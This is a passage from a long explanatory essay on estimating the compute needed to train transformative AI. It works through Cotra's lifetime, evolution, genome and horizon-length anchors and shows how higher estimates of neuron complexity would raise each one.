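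The brain's energy use also suggests a small multiplier. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, which is far from certain, learning would less than double the rate.

Many of the physical changes are slow as well. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. But simulating a slow change can still require tracking fast events, because some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes a few milliseconds apart. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, each FLOP per update would add 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP over a lifetime. It could often avoid this by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives.

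Konrad Kording suggests that the brain tunes its ion channels as well as its synapses, which could further raise the compute used in learning. The increase depends on how finely the brain tunes them. If a neuron has 30 types of channel and can adjust the density of each type separately on each of 45 branches, it has 1,350 adjustable densities, about as many as the 1,278 synapses in Hay's model cell. If it could set each density separately in 10,000 compartments, it would have 300,000, more than 200 times the number of synapses. But cells have to build new channels, which probably limits how often the densities change.

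Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, which gives up to 1e25 FLOP over a lifetime at 1e14 spikes per second. He accepts that the brain may learn in a way that requires far more compute, but he does not think ignorance about the method is a reason to choose a high figure as the best guess.

### How Cotra adjusted the figure

Cotra did not expect 1e24 FLOP to be enough to train a transformative model. That amount is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. For her "lifetime anchor", she assumed that the computation of a lifetime was the best biological guide to training compute and asked how much more the methods of 2020 would need.

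One reason for a higher estimate was that artificial networks need so much data. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading them at human speed would take about 100 lifetimes of 1e9 seconds. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on 10,000.

For language, the gap is wider than Cotra's figure suggests, because people don't read continuously for 32 years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how models store common phrases, estimates that an average college-aged person has experienced about 350 million words. GPT-3 was trained on more than 800 times as many tokens. According to the study, however, such comparisons may mislead, because people hear words along with many related sights and events,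 while a language model receives only text.

Training compute is roughly the compute used for each second of experience multiplied by the number of seconds. A larger model increases both. If a model runs at ten times the brain's rate of compute and, because it is larger, also needs about ten times as much experience, its training compute rises a hundredfold. This matters because Cotra had already assumed that a transformative model would run at about ten times the brain's rate.

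She also compared human products with their counterparts in nature. In a brief investigation, Paul Christiano found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If training a model is like making something, his figures suggest that training would take 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP. The analogy is loose, since training a network has little in common with building an aeroplane, but it suggests that 1e24 is optimistic.

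Babies may also start with useful expectations, for instance about faces, the edges of objects or the structure of language. Even if researchers could give a model the same expectations, they might need extra computation to find out how.

Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose an adjustment of 1,000, which gives a median of about 1e27 FLOP. She spread the probability over many orders of magnitude, with a long tail toward higher values, so the distribution gave substantial probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used or could easily have bought. Training AlphaStar had cost around $1 million. If $30 million to $1 billion could have produced a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would probably have spent it. She therefore ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions toward the top. This removed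 about 30% of the distribution and raised the median to about 1e28.

So the number that people quote as the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the computation of a lifetime.

Even after these changes, Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only about 5% in her forecast. She saw two main ways it could be right. A transformative model might be much smaller than a brain, running at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, and learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds. Or researchers might find a way for a large model to learn from far less data than existing trends implied. She thought both were unlikely. She also doubted that AI could go so abruptly from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the world economy to adding hundreds of trillions.

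All of these estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. The computation of a childhood stays the same, but the factor of 1,000 is a guess about how much less efficiently machines learn than people do, and better algorithms should reduce it. Google's PaLM model soon passed the unadjusted figure, with about 2.5e24 FLOP of training according to Epoch AI, a research group that summarised Cotra's work in 2022. PaLM did not transform the economy, so matching a childhood's computation was not enough with the methods of that time. PaLM is weaker evidence about whether 1e27 or 1e28 FLOP would be enough.

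### Whether a childhood is like a training run

One argument for using lifetime compute compares the genome to the code that programmers write before training, which sets a network's structure and learning rule. On this view, learning from experience corresponds to training, since people are not born knowing Mandarin or algebra. Evolution corresponds to the years that researchers spend designing the program, which don't count as part of the training run.

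The size of the genome seems to support this. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that listing the targets of the brain's 1e14 connections would take 37 bits per connection, or 3.7e15 bits in total. The genome has about 3e9 nucleotides, at two bits each, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. An adult's wiring therefore can't come from a complete plan in the DNA.

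Zador nevertheless thinks most animal behaviour is innate. The genome can contain rules for connecting neurons instead of listing every connection. A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, for example, can wire a grid of any size. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still build burrows like those of their biological parents. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) add that monkeys fear snakes soon after birth. They use artificial networks to study how a fairly simple genome could specify such capable circuits.

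Innate structure can also make learning faster. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, although they have to learn what is in each new place. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but must learn which face belongs to whom.

Zador describes two nested processes, an outer loop in which evolution shapes the brain over generations and an inner loop in which each animal learns. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) similarly argues that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. It also argues that comparisons with adults ignore how much people learn as infants and children. Lifetime compute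 at least includes this early learning, since it is counted from birth.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) built a version of the two loops by putting artificial networks through simulated natural selection combined with learning. They found that the resulting networks could then adapt rapidly to reach optimal performance. Measuring only the compute used in that final adaptation would give a small number and leave out the computation that made it possible. A forecaster who counts only the compute used in a human lifetime may be making the same error.

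A short set of instructions can take an enormous search to find, so the genome's small size doesn't answer this objection, even though it limits how much information evolution could pass on.

How much the objection matters depends on the task. Humans may spend more time learning than any other animal, and they did not evolve to write software. Innate knowledge should help more with seeing and moving than with the professional work that many forecasts are about. But that work also depends on general abilities that evolution produced, including the ability to learn quickly.

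Engineers can supply some of the missing structure by hand. For example, convolutional networks, whose design draws on the visual cortex, are designed to treat an object as the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Developers can also start from an already trained network. Zador points out that this usually passes on all or most of the network's weights, far more than an animal inherits through its genome. Developers then need to run the computation-heavy first stage of training only once and can reuse the result many times. A childhood may therefore be a better guide to the computation needed to teach a trained model something new than to that needed to train the first one.

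### What complex neurons do to the total

More complex neurons change the compute rate in this calculation but not the learning time, so if the rate has to cover the internal detail of every neuron, the total rises in proportion to the rate.

| What the rate covers | FLOP/s | FLOP over 1e9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's tasks, by any method | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Every neuron's spikes, using Branch-ELM | 2e18 | 2e27 |
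| Every neuron's spikes, using the seven-layer network | 2e21 | 2e30 |
| Every compartment of every neuron | 1e24, very loosely | 1e33, very loosely |

The last three rows describe the same childhood in a brain made entirely of Hay's pyramidal cells. Their totals differ by a factor of about 500,000 only because the programs imitate the cells differently. None of the three includes the extra compute needed to change the synapses as the child learns.

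Multiplying the 2e30 FLOP by Cotra's factor of 1,000, which gives 2e33 FLOP, would count some of the same inefficiency twice. Her factor is there partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. The 2e30 FLOP is the compute needed to run copies of biological neurons through a childhood. If the copies also learned the way biological neurons do, they would need only one childhood of experience.

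The effect is smaller if the rate covers only what the tasks require. Suppose that half of the 1e15 FLOP/s goes to synapses and half to working out when neurons fire, and that realistic dendrites make the second half ten times as expensive. The rate becomes

5e14 + 10 × 5e14 = 5.5e15 FLOP/s

and the lifetime total rises to 5.5e24 FLOP. If a program can perform the tasks without modelling neurons at all, the total stays where it was.

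Dendrites could also affect training compute through their role in learning. If they mainly carry error signals to the synapses, as Petrovici argues, gradient descent can take their place. But if they help children learn from so little data, a machine without an equivalent may need more experience. A machine that needed ten times as much would use ten times the training compute, even if it still ran at 1e15 FLOP/s. That would be a reason to raise the adjustment for inefficient learning in Cotra's calculation, but studies of single neurons have so far given no figure for it.

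## The compute spent by evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence. If engineers could rerun that process on a computer, the computation evolution used would be enough to make a human-level AI, so forecasters treat that amount as a rough upper limit on the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI describes evolution as a very large search that eventually came across the human brain.

The total compute spent by evolution is the number of animals alive at once, times the FLOP/s of each nervous system, times the seconds since the first neurons appeared.

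### A total made mostly of worms

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16. For the typical ancestor she takes a nematode, or roundworm, such as *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any moment. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. The total is

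1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each add up to 7e24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' 1e25. But the human population has been this large only very recently, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar throughout. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if each had lived for 1e9 seconds, all human brains in history would have performed only 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

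Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% and spent less time on it than on any other. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, partly because AI had already matched some abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects, with far less compute. Evolution running at 1e25 FLOP/s would use as much compute in a hundredth of a second as it took to train AlphaStar.

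### How the neuron model changes the answer

Shulman and Bostrom had already tried a similar calculation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), to find out whether computers would soon be fast enough to evolve intelligence with a genetic algorithm, a program that tests many candidate designs, keeps the best ones and varies them. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. But the program would still have to test its candidates, and to judge a creature's intelligence it would probably have to simulate the brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons rather than organisms.

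There are about 1e19 insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 1e24 neurons in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gave 1e25. Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 1e18.

They imagined rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year, using neuron models of different complexity. The total FLOP in the table is the speed in FLOP per second multiplied by the number of seconds in a year.

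| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1e3 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2e6 | 1e40 | 4e47 |
| Many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the low end of the speeds as 1e31, but their own inputs lead to 1e34.

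For the same animals over the same history, the choice of neuron model changes the total by ten orders of magnitude. Cotra assigns worms about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, near the low end of the range. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's larger population of neurons would give about 1e43 FLOP.

The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and the power of ordinary computers had been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. After a century of growth at that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach 1e31 FLOP/s, still a thousand times too slow for the row that requires the least compute. They concluded that rerunning evolution would be practical only if engineers could make the search enormously more efficient.

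### Estimates from energy

The total can also be bounded without counting any animals. In 2023, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt spent two months of part-time work reviewing criticisms of Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, build on a proposal by Ege Erdil, who started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and radiates back into space, about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that would pay for at most 1e47 bit erasures a year at 3 kelvin. Erdil then made several deductions:

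- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because evolution probably needed that many erasures for each FLOP
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems operate far from the limit
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy did nothing for evolution.

This left roughly 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human. Much of the sunlight reaching Earth bounces back into space or warms the air, so they reasoned that the average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule spent by a person. They got an upper bound of 6e40 FLOP using the energy the brain consumes, and 2e40 using the food the whole body consumes. Their best guesses were much lower, at 9e37 and 2e37.

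The upper bounds are close to Cotra's 1e41, but the agreement is weak evidence. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield 2e47 FLOP. Reaching 6e40 requires dividing that by about three million, so the result depends heavily on how much of the energy one thinks went into computation. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting energy to FLOP in this way "might be fundamentally flawed", and they posted their summary as an unpolished draft.

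These bounds also depend directly on the brain's FLOP/s. If a brain performs 2e18 FLOP/s on the same 20 watts, as the Branch-ELM figure would imply, each joule supports 2,000 times as many FLOP and the bound of 6e40 becomes 1e44. But that would apply the FLOP per joule estimated from imitating human pyramidal cells to all the computation in evolution, including that done by worms.

### Simulating the environment

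An animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so a program that reran evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's total covers only the neurons and may therefore be too low by many orders of magnitude.

The size of the error depends on how detailed the world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt took two of Sempere's examples, a computer that can run the video game *Minecraft* (5e11 FLOP/s) and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere (4e13 FLOP/s). Running them for 1e16 seconds takes 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41. But 1e21 worms would not fit into one game of *Minecraft*, and giving each worm its own game would take 5e48 FLOP. The blogger Meandering Moose considered simulating the Earth's living things and their environment atom by atom, which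 would take 1e60 FLOP even at one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think each atom would need much more compute than that.

If simulating the environment took as much compute as simulating the neurons, Cotra's total would only double. That much compute, 1e25 FLOP/s, comes to 2e10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is enough for a fairly detailed landscape. But it comes to only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, which is too little to simulate much physics around each one.

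Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and testing a creature's competence there might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. They also considered putting the evolving minds into robots, which would avoid the need to simulate the physical world. But robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

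Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. They came to think that success would defeat the purpose, because shrinking the planet and thinning out its animals would replace an estimate of the compute evolution used with a guess at how much it could have managed with. The same problem affects many ways of making the estimate more realistic, which is a good reason not to treat 1e41 as a strict upper limit.

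The count also leaves out the computation that living things do without neurons. Cotra acknowledges that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems.

### Evolution was not aiming at intelligence

Other considerations suggest that 1e41 is far too high. Natural selection favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and intelligence is often a poor way to do either. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of evolution also had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring.

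An engineer could avoid some of this waste. Cotra points out that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal reproduces also depends partly on luck, so natural selection was a very noisy test of each design. Artificial tests could be less noisy and could get harder in small steps.

Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to choose between them. Savings of that size would reduce Cotra's total to somewhere between 1e36 and 1e16 FLOP. The lower figure is implausibly small, less than it took to train the image classifier ResNet-152, so the largest savings cannot apply to her count. But the range is so wide that we can infer little from the history of animals about how much compute a well-designed search would need.

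Cotra expected engineers to improve on evolution, but she did not lower her median for any of this, partly to make up for the things she had not counted. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer whose work Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, gives a reason to be less optimistic. Evolution's search could include kinds of brain that the algorithms of 2020 could not represent, including brains whose structure changes during an animal's life. A search that needs less compute would still fail if it covered only designs that cannot do the job.

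A commenter on Erdil's LessWrong question *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* thinks the success of deep learning discredits the whole approach. Ahuja and Schmidt have a similar worry. They cite an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which is about two seconds of evolution on Cotra's figures. Anyone who expected abilities to keep pace with evolutionary compute would have predicted that GPT-4 would be no cleverer than a primitive worm. Another commenter replies that evolution's compute is an upper bound and nobody has to think that AI needs so much. That answers the objection, but it also makes the figure a very weak guide to when AI will arrive.

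### Observers find themselves only where evolution succeeded

Whether intelligence evolves on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Our own existence therefore does not show that the Earth's history contained enough computation to produce intelligence reliably. If only one run in a million succeeds, a project might need about a million runs, or 1e47 FLOP, to be fairly sure of success.

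Philosophers have not settled how to reason about this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

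The Self-Indication Assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there are far more observers like us if it does. This lets Cotra's total stand, but the same assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that one gives that idea any positive probability to begin with. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to look at the evolutionary record instead.

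That record includes convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently, and so did crows. Our own existence didn't require this, so it is evidence that learning and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. It doesn't settle whether the nervous system itself arose by luck, since it evolved only once, or whether the last steps to human intelligence did.

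Timing helps with the last stretch. Imagine a burglar with one hour to pick several locks, some of which would normally take far longer. Most attempts fail. In the rare successes, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard they are, and about as much time is left at the end. If evolution had to get through *n* such hard steps, the chance that a planet that eventually succeeds has done so by time *t*, out of a habitable lifetime *T*, is

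(t / T)ⁿ

About 80% of the Earth's habitable lifetime has passed. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them would have done so this early, and with a hundred steps almost none would have.

Hard steps should therefore be hundreds of millions of years apart, and the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are very unlikely to contain more than one. Erdil uses the same reasoning to argue that the change from apes to humans probably was not a hard step. If the abilities that matter for AI appeared only in the last ten million years, his argument leaves Cotra's total unchanged. Otherwise, he would raise it by up to six orders of magnitude.

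The correction may also be smaller than the number of failed planets suggests. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman's reply that running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for many times as long. A planet that got lucky among a million may have achieved only what a single, somewhat longer search would have.

### Do the findings on mammalian neurons apply to worms?

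Worm neurons are quite different from the pyramidal cells used to produce the high estimates. According to *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization*, *C. elegans* lacks the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce spikes in mammals, and most of its neurons probably communicate through graded potentials, which are voltages that rise and fall smoothly. *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons* reports that researchers have observed and modelled spikes in only two types of worm neuron, AWA and AVL. An average worm neuron has about 25 synapses, compared with 1,278 in the simulated pyramidal cell.

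Even so, worm neurons are more than simple switches. In the interneuron RIA, activity in one part of a fibre tracks the head's upward bends and activity in another part tracks its downward bends. Disrupting this separation changes how far the head bends, according to *Neuronal sub‐compartmentalization*. *C. elegans neurons have functional dendritic spines* (Cuentas-Condori, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2019) found that the worm's motor neurons have dendritic spines, as many mammalian neurons do. *Active propagation of dendritic electrical signals in C. elegans* challenges biologists' long-held assumption that signals spread passively through the worm's short fibres.

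Kuramochi and Doi (2017), in *A Computational Model Based on Multi-Regional Calcium Imaging Represents the Spatio-Temporal Dynamics*, modelled a salt-sensing neuron as three connected units because they considered a single point too unrealistic. If every worm neuron needed three units instead of one, Cotra's total would rise to about 3e41 FLOP. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in her number of worms, which alone covers a factor of 100.

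Graded signalling could matter much more. Cotra's allowance of about one FLOP per synapse per second suits synapses that receive occasional spikes. A graded synapse transmits continuously, so a program has to keep updating it. At 100 updates a second, a worm's synapses need 7.5e5 FLOP/s, and the evolutionary total becomes 7.5e42 FLOP. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for each of the worm's 302 neurons would raise the total to nearly 4e45, and neither increase comes from complex dendrites.

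The mammals' share of the compute also needs checking, because it is small only as long as each of their neurons takes little compute. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that 100 billion mammals, each with a mouse-sized brain of 1e8 neurons, had been alive at every moment of the last 100 million years. The estimate for the worms stays at Cotra's 1e41 throughout.

| Compute per mammalian neuron | All humans ever | Other mammals | Total with worms |
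|---|---|---|---|
| 1e4 FLOP/s (1e15 for a human brain) | 1e35 | 3e38 | 1e41 |
| 2e7 FLOP/s (Branch-ELM) | 2e38 | 6e41 | 7e41 |
| 2e10 FLOP/s (seven-layer network) | 2e41 | 6e44 | 6e44 |

With the seven-layer network, mammals would account for far more compute than the worms and raise the total several thousandfold. With Branch-ELM, the total would rise sevenfold, or roughly double if only a fifth of mammalian neurons were as complicated as a pyramidal cell. If a program can produce a mammal's behaviour without copying individual spikes, the worms still account for nearly all of the total.

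## From running cost to training compute, with a higher neuron estimate followed through

Cotra gave the lifetime and evolutionary totals a combined weight of only 15% in her forecast. She gave another 65% to three "neural network anchors", which are estimates of how much compute it would take to train an artificial network of roughly the brain's size, based on the brain's compute per second. Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s therefore had a large influence on predictions of when AI will arrive. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, took their training requirements from the same method.

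### Inferring the number of parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for text, this amount of data is three or four words. A model that runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads a thousand times faster than a person therefore counts as brain-sized.

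To get from FLOP to parameters, she estimated how much arithmetic a network does with each one. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, which is one run through the network from input to output. She expected 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough, since people read about four words a second and take a tenth to a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a ratio of about 30, which gives

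1e16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3e14 parameters

This is within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain.

The ratio between computation and parameters can vary a lot. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of calculation, but its designers tuned only parts of its evaluation function automatically. GShard, a large language model, has many parameters but uses only a small fraction of them in each pass. Cotra expected researchers to look for designs with fewer parameters, because those need less training data.

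### Data and horizon length

Her formula for the network anchors is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it has to learn from. Her central value for α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

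Training works by making small changes to a model and keeping those that help. The effective horizon length is how much experience the model must go through, on average, before anyone can tell whether a change helped. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI horizons back to this idea. A language model's next-word prediction can be checked immediately, so its horizon is less than a second. A model could instead spend several subjective years on a novel or a mathematical proof before a person judged the result. Each data point would then require years of subjective time, although fast hardware might run them in a few hours.

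In one of her examples, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the training compute is

1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

Her text gives 1e11 as the number of parameters, but her answer matches 3e9. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020, the training would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns games.

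Putting 3e14 parameters into the same formula gives about 6.5e14 data points, or two per parameter. For horizons of half a minute, nine hours and one year, training compute is about 2e32, 2e35 and 2e38 FLOP. These products are 2 to 20 times higher than the medians she reports, which she calculated from probability distributions for all the inputs.

### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided horizons into short (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, or about 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to 32 years).

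Models with short horizons can already do useful work. A company could train a customer service model on call transcripts, for example, because the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But Cotra thought that a single model with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Gradient descent needs far more examples than people do, and she saw no sign that researchers would soon design a more efficient method by hand. She expected that training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. To tell which of two similar models learns better, a trainer may have to watch both learn something difficult. Similarly, when natural selection shaped animals' ability to learn, feedback came about once per generation, after months or years.

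The horizon could be much shorter than that for several reasons. People can reward behaviour before its benefits arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Developers can also break a long task into short ones. Karnofsky points out that a model trained only to write a good next sentence might produce a long essay by doing so repeatedly. And a model may need little practice at the skills that play out over the longest periods. OpenAI Five used a horizon of about two minutes and still learned to beat people at a game that lasts about 20 minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

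Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so the 20% share requires more than 100,000 times as much compute as the 80% share. Technical reviewers told Karnofsky that the treatment of task types was the most contentious part of the forecast.

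Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* tries to rule out the short horizon using results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it. Its argument is that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, but had not become as capable as people in general. This confuses the length of a task with the length of a training signal. A model can do a day's work even if most of its training consisted of predicting the next word. The short-horizon anchor predicts that a model would be transformative after about 1e31 FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, so the failure of much smaller training runs to produce one doesn't refute it.

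### The genome anchor

Evolution searched through genomes rather than setting each synapse separately, and the human genome holds only about 7.5e8 bytes. The genome anchor therefore uses the same formula with 7.5e8 parameters in place of 3e14. It keeps the running rate at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, because a genome has to build a whole brain before its performance can be measured. For the same reason, it assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The median training compute is about 3e33 FLOP.

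A model of this kind would do millions of times more arithmetic per parameter than ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one quickly, since they would have to discover something like the rules by which a genome builds a brain. She reasoned that if this were easy, they would already be using such designs to save money. She found it more plausible to read the anchor as a guess about an ordinary network that uses the genome's size to estimate how many of the data points need a long horizon.

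Her video game example counts against both readings. If a model needed only one hour-long data point for each of 7.5e8 parameters, teaching it to learn new games would take 2.7e23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million. As of 2020, researchers had tried without success to build models that learn complex skills in this way.

### The weights

A weight in Cotra's forecast is the probability that an anchor describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

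| Anchor | How it estimates training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one childhood, adjusted upward | 5% |
| Short horizon | 3e14 parameters, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, 1 to 32 years per data point | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e14 parameters, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 30% |
| Long horizon | 3e14 parameters, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 15% |
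| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

Not all summaries of the forecast agree with this. Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, although the three network anchors still add up to 65%.

She treated the long horizon, where nobody finds a shortcut to training long-term skills, as a cautious default. She thought there was an 80% chance that the compute it requires, or less, would be enough. She moved probability toward shorter horizons because she expected researchers to find some of the shortcuts. For the last 10%, where even evolution's compute is too little, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

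The anchors that need less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the forecast's midpoint falls within it. Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. A higher neuron estimate would therefore affect the forecast's central date mainly through this anchor.

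### A hundredfold and a millionfold increase

Karnofsky lists an underestimate of the brain's effective size among the ways the forecast could be wrong. The table below shows how each anchor changes if the brain's rate is 100 or 1,000,000 times 1e15 FLOP/s. The first increase gives 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. The second gives 1e21 FLOP/s, which is Dettmers' figure and about half the rate needed to copy every neuron with the seven-layer network.

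| Anchor | Original median (FLOP) | Brain's rate × 100 | Brain's rate × 1e6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 | 1e29 | 1e33 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 1e33 to 4e34 | 1e37 to 6e41 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3e35 | 3e39 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 3e36 to 1e38 | 3e40 to 2e45 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1e40 to 4e41 | 1e44 to 6e48 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1.3e41 to 1e43 | 3e44 to 1e47 |

The lifetime anchor rises by the same factor as the rate. The table starts from 1e27, the median before Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already tried, because ruling them out would change a higher figure much less.

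The genome anchor also rises by the same factor. More complex neurons take more compute to run, but they don't make the genome longer, so the number of parameters and the amount of data stay the same.

For the network anchors, the lower figure in each cell assumes that the number of parameters stays at 3e14, and the higher one that it grows in proportion to the rate. If it grows, the rate enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the data:

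increase in training compute = factor × factor^0.8 = factor^1.8

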